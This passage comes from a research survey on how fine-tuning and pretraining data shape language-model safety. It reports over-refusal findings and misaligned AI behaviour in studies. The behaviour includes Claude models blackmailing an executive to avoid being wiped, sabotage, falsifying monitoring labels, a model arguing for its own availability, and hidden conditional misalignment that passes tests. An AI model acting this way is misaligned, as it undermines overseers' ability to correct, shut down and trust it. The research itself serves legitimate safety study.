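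Other results from 2026 are mixed. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, improved behaviour in agent tests. Some of the effect lasted through reinforcement learning. The section "Which fine-tuning examples make a model safer?" discusses that work further, along with Claude's blackmail behaviour. Baines and colleagues also cite *Constitutional midtraining* (Cho and colleagues, 2026), which found benefits in several settings but weaker ones when the model was under pressure or its later training conflicted with the documents. Baines and colleagues' own evidence comes mostly from one invented task with a single run per condition, and they expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones used in their study.

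These results also give developers a reason to test behaviour directly. The Charter model fine-tuned with 2 percent contrary examples answered questions about the rules as well as the one without them, and was about as likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. A developer who only questioned the two models would have found them nearly identical, but one followed the Charter in nine out of ten cases and the other in about one out of eight.

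## Which fine-tuning examples make a model safer?

Fine-tuning examples teach an assistant's behaviour more directly than documents about AI do. The standard safety example is a harmful request followed by a refusal. A few hundred of these make a chatbot noticeably safer, but too many can make it refuse harmless requests. They also do little in situations unlike the examples. Recent work suggests that a model learns more from answers that make a good decision if they also explain it.

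### How many refusals are enough?

In an influential early experiment, reported in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed 20,000 general instructions with 100 to 2,000 harmful ones and fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on each mixture. Each harmful instruction was paired with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Without these safety examples, one of the models gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, roughly 2 to 5 percent of the mixture, made the answers much less harmful and hardly changed scores on general tests.

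With 2,000 examples, the model also gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that resembled harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their data contained too few such harmless questions. If every training prompt containing the word "kill" is paired with a refusal, a model can fit the data by refusing any prompt that contains the word.

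The form of the prompts mattered too. Models trained on questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful commands more often than models trained on commands ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house").

### Adding harmless lookalikes

Later datasets included the missing harmless prompts. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) built WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 examples in four groups: plain harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, jailbreaks, and harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. They added different groups to a large set of general instructions and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each mixture.

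| WildJailbreak groups used | Plain harmful requests answered | Jailbreaks answered | Harmless jailbreak lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful groups | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Both plain groups | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Both jailbreak-style groups | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

Each group of examples mostly helped with prompts like its own. The jailbreaks in this test came from the same generator as the training data, which inflated the results. An older set of jailbreaks written by people succeeded 14 percent of the time against the model trained on all four groups. The number of examples mattered more here than it had for plain requests. The first 2,000 made a clear difference, but raising a combined score for safety and helpfulness above 95 percent took up to 60,000.

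CoCoNot, also from 2024, covers many kinds of request that a model shouldn't simply comply with, not only dangerous ones. It has about 11,000 examples of these requests and about 900 to counteract over-refusal.

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a much smaller set is enough if half of it consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. The table gives averages over six sets of harmful prompts and five sets of harmless ones.

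| Fine-tuning examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 harmful requests with safe answers | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 2,400 harmless lookalikes with helpful answers | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| 1,200 of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, 19,000 examples, all harmful | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 examples | 10.8% | 28.5% |

The mixed set beat WildJailbreak on both averages with less than a hundredth of the data, but the over-refusal result depends on the test. On XSTest, a set of handwritten harmless questions, the model trained on WildJailbreak refused 6.4 percent and the one trained on the mixed set refused 34.8 percent. The mixed set did far better on FalseReject (refusal rates of 10.5 against 48.7 percent), but Li and colleagues had modelled their harmless examples on the method behind that test.

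The harmful prompts were chosen with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that Rathi and Radford used to find medical features. Features that were active more often in harmful prompts than in ordinary ones counted as safety features. A program then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new safety features per word. When the program didn't adjust for length, it tended to pick long jailbreaks, and the model trained on them handled short, direct requests worse.

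In a test with 1,200 examples from one dataset, this method reduced unsafe answers to an average of 8.9 percent, compared with 13.1 percent for random selection. Li and colleagues credit the wider coverage of risks. But when they picked prompts to cover as few safety features as possible, the average was 13.2 percent, almost the same as random selection. If coverage were the main cause, that set should have done clearly worse than the random one.

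Careful selection worked for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), training on 700 selected examples made these models about as safe as training on 40,000 examples from the WildJailbreak dataset. Reaching a similar result took 5,616 examples when a language model acted as judge to select them, and 21,566 when simple rules were used.

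The number of safety examples needed also depends on the training method. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) studies how to keep a model safe while a customer fine-tunes it for a task. With 10 safety examples, training the model to imitate the answers left a harmfulness score of 31.5. A method that compares whole probability distributions over the next token lowered the score to 4.6 with the same 10 examples, and ordinary imitation needed at least 100 to match it. In a similar setting, *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that model-written safety examples preserve a model's safety training when they make up 10 percent of the mixture. Where possible, half of these examples use prompts that the model had first answered unsafely. But *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) again found that too many safety examples led models to reject harmless requests.

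### Examples that include the reasons

All of these examples prepare a model for a user who asks for something harmful. An agent can also do harm that nobody requested, and practice at refusing requests may not prevent it. Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models in 2025. In one fictional test, Claude handles a company's email and learns that an executive is about to have Claude wiped and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

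*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, describes how the company tried to fix this. The team began with training data that closely resembled the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, for instance by sabotaging a competing system. The team had Claude respond to them, kept about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those. The average rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22 to 15 percent across tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

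The team then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt. The most effective instruction told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, avoid deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave the final decision to people. The team deleted the instruction before training so the model would learn to answer this way without it. The new responses discussed the ethics of the choice at more length, and training on them cut the rate to about 3 percent. The reasons were in the visible answer because the team had switched off Claude's separate reasoning step for this data.

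Anthropic concludes that the reasons matter more than the actions. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons, because the instruction also asked for honesty and deference to people, so the new responses may have been better in other ways.

In the most efficient dataset, called "difficult advice", the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be allowed to affect without human approval. Attacks are getting faster, but an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why operators and executives should decide, and suggests automating only small, reversible measures.

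| Examples added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | 0 to 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewrite | not given | 19% |

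The advice data worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios and used 1/28 as much text. The report gives the advice data's result as zero in one place and implies about 1 percent in another.

The last row shows how much the results depended on the quality of the answers. Claude first drafted each answer with an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A second copy of Claude then rewrote the draft after comparing it with the relevant section of the constitution. Without this rewrite, the advice data, which consisted of conversations about ethical dilemmas, barely improved the model.

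### Why training close to the test can mislead

A model can learn to avoid blackmail in a test by learning to recognize such tests. Test-like scenarios all combine a strong goal with a tempting way to cheat. A model that behaves well whenever it sees this combination will get a good score, but it may not have learned to do so in other situations, such as a long coding task where deleting a failed check is easier than fixing the fault.

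Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on a broader, held-out automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

Training on the test also makes the score less informative, because a low rate of misbehavior no longer shows how the model handles unfamiliar situations. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on its agentic misalignment test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of its safety, because it and Sonnet 4.5 were the two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test.

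The difficult-advice data looks very different from the test, so the low rate is better evidence of a general improvement. The model trained on it also did best overall on an older version of the broader assessment. But the team compared many datasets on the same three tests, so the best dataset's scores may somewhat overstate how well it works.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents before fine-tuning, as Tice and colleagues did in *Alignment Pretraining*. Some documents discussed the constitution, which gives reasons for its values as well as stating them (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*). Others were stories in which AI characters acted on those values in situations unlike the test. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These models had received only a short, general fine-tuning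 and the test covered only blackmail, so the 19 percent isn't comparable with the 3 percent from the earlier experiment.

Adding more documents kept lowering the rate of misaligned behaviour, up to 350 million tokens. Models learned the constitution's contents less well when the documents were rewritten as questions and answers. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and stayed calm in hard conversations. Adding these stories reduced misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content was necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

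The documents only partly changed how the models described themselves. Answers to "What does Claude think?" still differed from answers to "What do you think?", and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap.

The team also changed the exercises used in reinforcement learning. Most contained a harmful request and little or no system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). The team kept the requests but added varied system prompts and definitions of tools that an agent might have, although Claude never needed the tools. Models trained on a mixture that included the modified exercises improved faster on the misalignment tests, probably because they were less likely to learn to behave safely only in plain chats. The report's introduction describes the improvement as substantial, but its results section calls it "small but significant".

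Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the gains would last by putting four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. One had only general fine-tuning, and three had also learned from constitution documents. The versions that were better aligned at the start stayed ahead throughout. But the exercises rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the gains would survive long training on tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and the researchers don't claim that it does. In an invented trading world, Baines and colleagues found that the benefit of documents was much smaller after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on examples.

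### Where did the blackmail come from?

Anthropic had two main hypotheses about the blackmail. Badly designed rewards in post-training might have encouraged it by accident, or it might have come from the pretrained model and post-training had failed to discourage it. The company now considers the second largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so it gave the model little guidance on how to act as an agent with access to email. On this account, the model continued the test as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, behaving as the AI characters in its pretraining text would have.

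Several results fit this account. Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller model. Misalignment fell slightly and then levelled off, but it should have risen if that data had been causing it. Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment rate with no change to the fine-tuning data.

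This is good evidence of a gap in the safety training, but weaker evidence that fiction about AI filled it. The reduced run concentrated on alignment data, so it provides little evidence about training in coding and other skills, where rewards for reaching a goal at any cost seem more likely to arise. The name may have had an effect only because Claude's safety training is tied to the name "Claude". The stories show that new text can reduce blackmail, which doesn't prove that old text caused it. A direct test would compare large models pretrained with and without fiction about AI. Tice and colleagues came closest, but their model was small and their filter also removed neutral writing about AI.

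All of these results come from Anthropic testing its own models. It wrote the constitution, generated the data and designed the tests, and outsiders can't retrain Claude Sonnet 4 to check the figures. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios it hasn't tried. In July 2026, it published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, with four new case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers.

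### Do reasons help in other models?

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested Anthropic's idea independently on small open models. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems with boxed final answers, then asked it about other subjects, such as gift ideas. It boxed only 10.3 percent of those answers. When each training answer began with a first-person statement that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the figure rose to 94.5 percent.

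Part of this gain did not depend on the content of the reason. A neutral sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set raised boxing to 62.5 percent, and the other filler sentences De la Fuente and Conmy tried reached at least 21.5 percent. They can't explain this. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports something similar for a classifier trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe and give a reason. The classifier kept part of the benefit even when the reasons in its training data came from other prompts. A developer who wants to show that reasons help should therefore also train a model on irrelevant text of similar length.

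De la Fuente and Conmy also trained models to care about animals and to want to keep running. Both traits were strongest when the training answers explained them most fully. After training on detailed arguments for its own survival, a model playing a university help-desk assistant argued that it should stay available during a system migration, although the user had repeatedly asked only for a short incident note. Including reasons in training answers can therefore spread a bad trait as well as a good one, so an error in a safety dataset's reasoning may do more damage than an error in a refusal without reasons.

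### Who should write the answers?

Language models now write most of the answers in safety fine-tuning data. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for WildJailbreak and for Bianchi and colleagues, and Claude wrote them for Anthropic. None of these studies compared model-written answers with human-written ones, so they can't show whether human writing would make a model safer. The section "Who writes and labels harmful examples, and on what terms?" covers the human writers and labelers.

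The choice of model to write the answers matters. De la Fuente and Conmy had either GPT-4.1 or the small model itself rewrite the same initial answers, then fine-tuned the small model on them. GPT-4.1's versions instilled the traits more strongly, but they also lowered the small model's score on graduate-level science questions more. Answers from Claude Sonnet 5, a much more capable model, lowered the score too, but answers from a larger model in the small model's own family did not. This is probably because training on text in an unfamiliar style disrupts how a model has learned to reason.

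Mixing a model's own answers into its safety training data can reduce the damage to its other abilities. In one experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on Claude-written answers from *Model Spec Midtraining*, which were meant to make it less inclined to protect itself. Training on those answers alone lowered its science score. Adding ordinary questions that the model had answered itself recovered most of the loss, and harmful actions in the tests stayed rare. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same questions did not restore the score.

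The order of training also mattered. When the model's own answers came after the safety examples instead of alongside them, its science score recovered but the safer behaviour weakened. De la Fuente and Conmy also saw safer behaviour weaken when they continued training two finished models on harmless questions and answers. At its worst point, the model with only safety fine-tuning had lost 88 percent of its improvement, while the one that had first learned from documents about the desired values had lost 39 percent. They ran each test only once, but the gap is large.

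## How can narrow or harmless-looking fine-tuning data make a model less safe?

A company that builds a product on an existing model often fine-tunes it on its own data, such as customer questions or computer code, to make it better at a particular job. This training can also change the model in ways the company doesn't expect. Harmless examples can weaken the model's refusals, and a narrow set of flawed ones can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

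### Ordinary data and lost refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave an influential early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions with answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

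| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Openly harmful data did much more damage: 100 such examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 91.8 percent. But a customer with no bad intentions could cause the smaller loss of safety from harmless-looking data without noticing it. Using larger learning rates and smaller batches than the official guidelines recommend generally made that loss worse. Adding 250 to 1,000 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples to Alpaca repaired only part of the damage, leaving GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate at about 20 to 22 percent.

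Studies of newer models disagree about how much safety is lost. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that harmless data only modestly weakened the safety of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They also found that some supposedly harmless datasets used in earlier work contain examples that content moderation flags. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss in small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models after training on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that also weakened Maini and colleagues' models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, saw attack success rise from near zero to as much as 85.7 percent after training on 100 harmless examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar maximum of 87 percent for models that process sound, but only with specially selected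 recordings.

Differences in the original safety training may explain part of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues used models that their developers had safety-trained, while the model that Guo and colleagues analysed most closely had learned to refuse from the Align-10k training set. The evidence also comes mostly from small open models, so it doesn't establish how much safety the leading commercial models of 2026 would lose.

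Guo and colleagues also looked at what happens inside a model that stops refusing. After each layer of the network, they translated the model's intermediate state into scores for possible next words, then compared the highest score for a refusing word with the highest score for a compliant one. In the safe model, the refusing score became the higher of the two in the late layers, and the model refused. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusing score still rose, but the compliant score rose earlier and higher. The fine-tuned model apparently still detected that the request was harmful but no longer refused it.

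Two further results support this interpretation. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals, and beginning the answer with a fixed refusal phrase could halve attack success without any training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including that safety training may mainly affect the first words of an answer, or that a model may drift back towards its pretraining because pretraining used far more data.

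Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning did comparable damage whether the examples were chosen at random or because they conflicted most or least with the model's safety training. If that holds generally, removing a few bad examples won't protect a model from this kind of damage. Removing them may still work when specific examples are responsible, and "Can harmful training examples be found before training?" covers methods for finding those examples.

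### From insecure code to bad advice

A model that has lost its refusals complies with more harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also produce harm that nobody requested. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on programming tasks in which the assistant, without warning users, wrote code with security flaws they hadn't asked for. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

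The researchers measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold was meant to exclude nonsense from a model that had merely become less capable. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports a misalignment rate of 20 percent for GPT-4o, rising to 65 percent when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

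The original experiment included two control datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment.

The second control shows that the flawed code alone doesn't cause the effect, because both groups of models learned to write it. The difference lay in what the code implied about the assistant, which seems malicious or careless if it slips a security flaw into a stranger's program but helpful if it writes the same code for a teacher. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching version was harmless because a model could explain the assistant's behaviour without assuming bad intentions.

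*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) found signs of this in the training process. Giordani calculated how each example would change the parameters of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter programming model. Examples from the same dataset tended to push the parameters in similar directions, but the directions often were unrelated or opposite between the two datasets, even though the answers were identical.

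Dubiński and colleagues later found some misalignment in the control too. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and then put the usual questions inside a request for class materials. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, but almost never did so when they asked the questions plainly. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.4 percent or less. Stating a legitimate purpose in the request therefore removes most of the harm but may leave some that appears only in similar requests. Developers who need examples of vulnerable code are still better off keeping the explanation of what the code is for.

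### Why does narrow training have such broad effects?

There are several competing explanations, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) treats the question as open. The explanations make different predictions, but the evidence for each comes from a different combination of data, models and training methods.

According to the persona explanation, a model learns many personas in pretraining, and fine-tuning on flawed examples strengthens a bad one. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main evidence. One group found a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a toxic persona. This direction strongly controls emergent misalignment and can be used to predict which fine-tuned models will show it. Another group found that models trained on different flawed datasets develop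 similar internal representations of misalignment.

Tagade and colleagues think that fine-tuning destabilises the assistant's normal character without replacing it with a coherent malicious one. They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. The models' ability to tell their own summaries from Claude's also fell to about chance in nearly every case. However, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code mostly kept its identity, unless the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code.

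They then tried to repair a misaligned GPT-4.1 by training it to recognise its own writing. This cut average misalignment across four tests from 0.49 to below 0.1, but so did training on general-knowledge questions, which have nothing to do with identity. The repair is therefore weak evidence for their explanation. Self-recognition training had a more distinctive effect when it came before training on the flawed data, because it was the only method that never made misalignment substantially worse in any of their tests.

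The evidence for the implied-intent explanation comes from the teaching control and Giordani's measurements, but the explanation doesn't fit some other datasets well. The flawed data in the GPT-4.1 repair experiment consisted of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and someone with odd taste in art doesn't seem to intend any harm. A defender could reply that a model treats any unusual preference as a sign that someone rejects ordinary norms, but that is close to the persona explanation.

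Giordani prefers a third explanation, in which flawed data erodes earlier safety training and lets the base model's behaviour return. He measured how likely three versions of the Qwen model were to produce an answer about wanting to kill dangerous humans. The probability was similar and fairly high for the base model and the model fine-tuned on insecure code, and much lower for the normal assistant. But on a simple version of this explanation, harmless fine-tuning should have a similar effect. Domingues and colleagues tested this with twelve flawed datasets. For each one, they also trained a model on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no emergent misalignment. If erosion does happen, something in the flawed answers must cause it.

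Other explanations focus on the training process. A model could fit the insecure-code data by learning a narrow rule, such as "write flawed code when asked to program", or by behaving worse in general. Dubiński and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which the model represented these two solutions separately and fine-tuning led to the general one by default. This would explain why the behaviour spreads, but not what the general solution consists of. The explanations may therefore be partly compatible. Implied intent could determine whether an example pushes the model towards bad behaviour, and the training process could favour a change in the model's whole character over a narrow rule.

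Poor measurement makes the dispute harder to settle. Most studies reuse the original questions or another small set, and the misbehaviour rates they report depend on the grader and the cut-off scores. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test called EMERGE, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. It excludes items on the subject of the fine-tuning data and compares each model with the same model before fine-tuning. Across eight open models and thirteen flawed datasets, models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways, which fits poorly with the idea that they all adopt the same villainous persona. The team trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

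### Where does the misbehaviour spread?

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied which prompts bring out emergent misalignment. They built twelve datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers from one combination at a time, then tested them on all twelve.

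Misalignment spread more across subjects than across tasks. A model trained to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice too, but less likely to write harmful summaries of medical texts. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling someone what to do. The same pattern appeared in an artificial language in which researchers controlled how similar the subjects and tasks were. There, misalignment also spread further when the model had learned a task well beforehand.

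A company that fine-tunes a model to give advice on one subject should therefore test its advice on other subjects. Askin and colleagues also found that further training on good answers from almost any of the twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero on their tests, even when the task and subject differed from those in the flawed data. But a model can pass tests like these and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the flawed data.

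### Why diluting bad data can hide the problem

Flawed examples in real training data are usually a small part of a large, mostly good dataset, and earlier research had suggested that adding good data reduces emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing the insecure-code examples with helpful, harmless conversations in different proportions. They asked the resulting models the usual questions, first plainly and then with an instruction to write the answer as text inside a Python program.

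| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, program format | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, program format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the training mixture, the models looked almost normal when asked questions plainly. The program format brought the misalignment back, even with only 5 percent insecure code, although the questions had nothing to do with programming. The team calls this conditional misalignment because it depends on a cue from the training data.

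The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, all the fish recipes in the training data contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest of the recipes were normal. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 percent fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

A likely explanation is that good examples teach the model where to behave well. If all the bad behaviour in the data appears next to code, the model can fit both the good and bad examples by behaving badly only near code. More good conversations make this distinction clearer without contradicting what the model learned about code. If so, good examples should help most when they share the format and subject of the bad ones, but to write such examples, a developer has to know what the bad ones look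 like.

Good data worked better when it came after the insecure code than when it was mixed in. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations, the share of misaligned answers in program format fell to 0.41 percent. This was far below the rates for the mixtures, but still about ten times the rate for plain questions.

In a larger and less encouraging study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more generally. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chats then removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained when the models acted as agents. This fits Anthropic's explanation of why its Claude 4 models engaged in blackmail.

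Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer gives the flawed examples an instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to the instruction, much as it can with the teacher's request for insecure code. Anthropic reported that the method reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in reinforcement learning, and has begun using it to train Claude. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, it also reduced misalignment on plain questions, but the instruction became a cue for misaligned answers. Some harmless instructions had the same effect, including one that told the model to be as truth-seeking as possible.

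The method left less conditional misalignment when the training answers came from the model itself. After training on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 21.6 percent of the time if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6 percent if they were its own. Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1. All these experiments used small fine-tuning sets, and the team didn't test reinforcement learning.

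Diluting bad examples with good data reduces the misbehaviour users ordinarily see, but it makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to find, because a tester who doesn't know what the bad examples looked like is unlikely to guess the cue that triggers it. A developer who discovers a batch of flawed data should remove it, retrain if possible, and keep a copy for designing tests that resemble it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

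Removing flawed examples requires some way to recognise them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which the text contains no recognisable flaw.

In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards every output that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" more often than before. Students of misaligned teachers became misaligned in a similar way.

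Cloud and colleagues found that this generally requires the teacher and the student to start from the same model. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Suppose both start with parameters θ₀, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ, so that its parameters are θ₀ + Δ. The student takes one small training step to make its outputs for some input more like the teacher's. With squared error, that step is approximately

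ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size and J describes how the outputs for that input change when each parameter changes. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different parameters, its outputs differ from the teacher's for other reasons as well, and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step and doesn't show that the student will pick up enough of the change to behave differently.

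*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data that the other model generated, often doesn't occur. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small addition, whose size depends on a number called the rank. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a preference for cats passed on most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Both effects faded at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when the team trained all the parameters.

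The effect also depended on the standing instructions in the prompt. With Qwen's default instructions in both training and testing, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 percent of its answers, compared with 8.9 percent before training. Without instructions in the test, the same student's figure was 12.9 percent. When the instructions in both training and testing told the model it was ChatGPT, the highest figure was 97.9 percent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on a trait. They couldn't examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had reliably found subliminal learning, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

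Askin and colleagues' experiments suggest that misalignment passes on more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. They made teacher models misaligned by training them on harmful answers from one of their twelve combinations. The students started from the same original model and trained on the teachers' answers to either harmless everyday prompts or mathematics problems. Another model removed any misaligned answers to the everyday prompts before the students trained on them. The table gives the students' share of misaligned answers after training, for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The original model's rate was 6.7 percent, and the teachers' average was 83.3 percent.

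| Training method | Everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Student imitates the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student writes answers, teacher scores each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible token | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The middle row is the most surprising because the student is never trained on text the teacher wrote. It learns only from how likely the teacher would have been to write the student's own words. In another test, the team removed the student's misaligned answers, about 15 to 20 percent of the total, before each update, and the student still became just as misaligned. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, called on-policy distillation, to transfer a capable model's skills to another model.

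The team also trained students using one model as the teacher and text written by another. For example, a student could learn from the probabilities of a teacher that gave bad medical tutoring while reading answers by a model trained to write harmful summaries about sport. In such cases, the student's misbehaviour followed the teacher's pattern. The text mainly affected how much of the misbehaviour passed on, which explains why mathematics problems transmitted less of it than everyday prompts.

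These results don't refute Nief and colleagues, since Askin and colleagues also trained their models with LoRA. Unlike number lists, the everyday answers may also have contained slightly bad advice that the filter missed. But mathematics problems leave little room for bad advice, and rates still rose to about four times the original model's.

Developers who train on text written by language models therefore need to do more than check it for harmful content. They also need to know which model wrote it, whether that model was well behaved, and whether it shares a starting point with the model being trained. The last condition is common, because developers often use one version of a model to produce data for the next. De la Fuente and Conmy found that a model's own answers help to preserve its abilities, which gives developers another reason to do so. If developers recorded where each text came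 from, they could find and remove the output of a model that later turned out to be misaligned, even if every document looked harmless.

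## Can harmful training examples be found before training?

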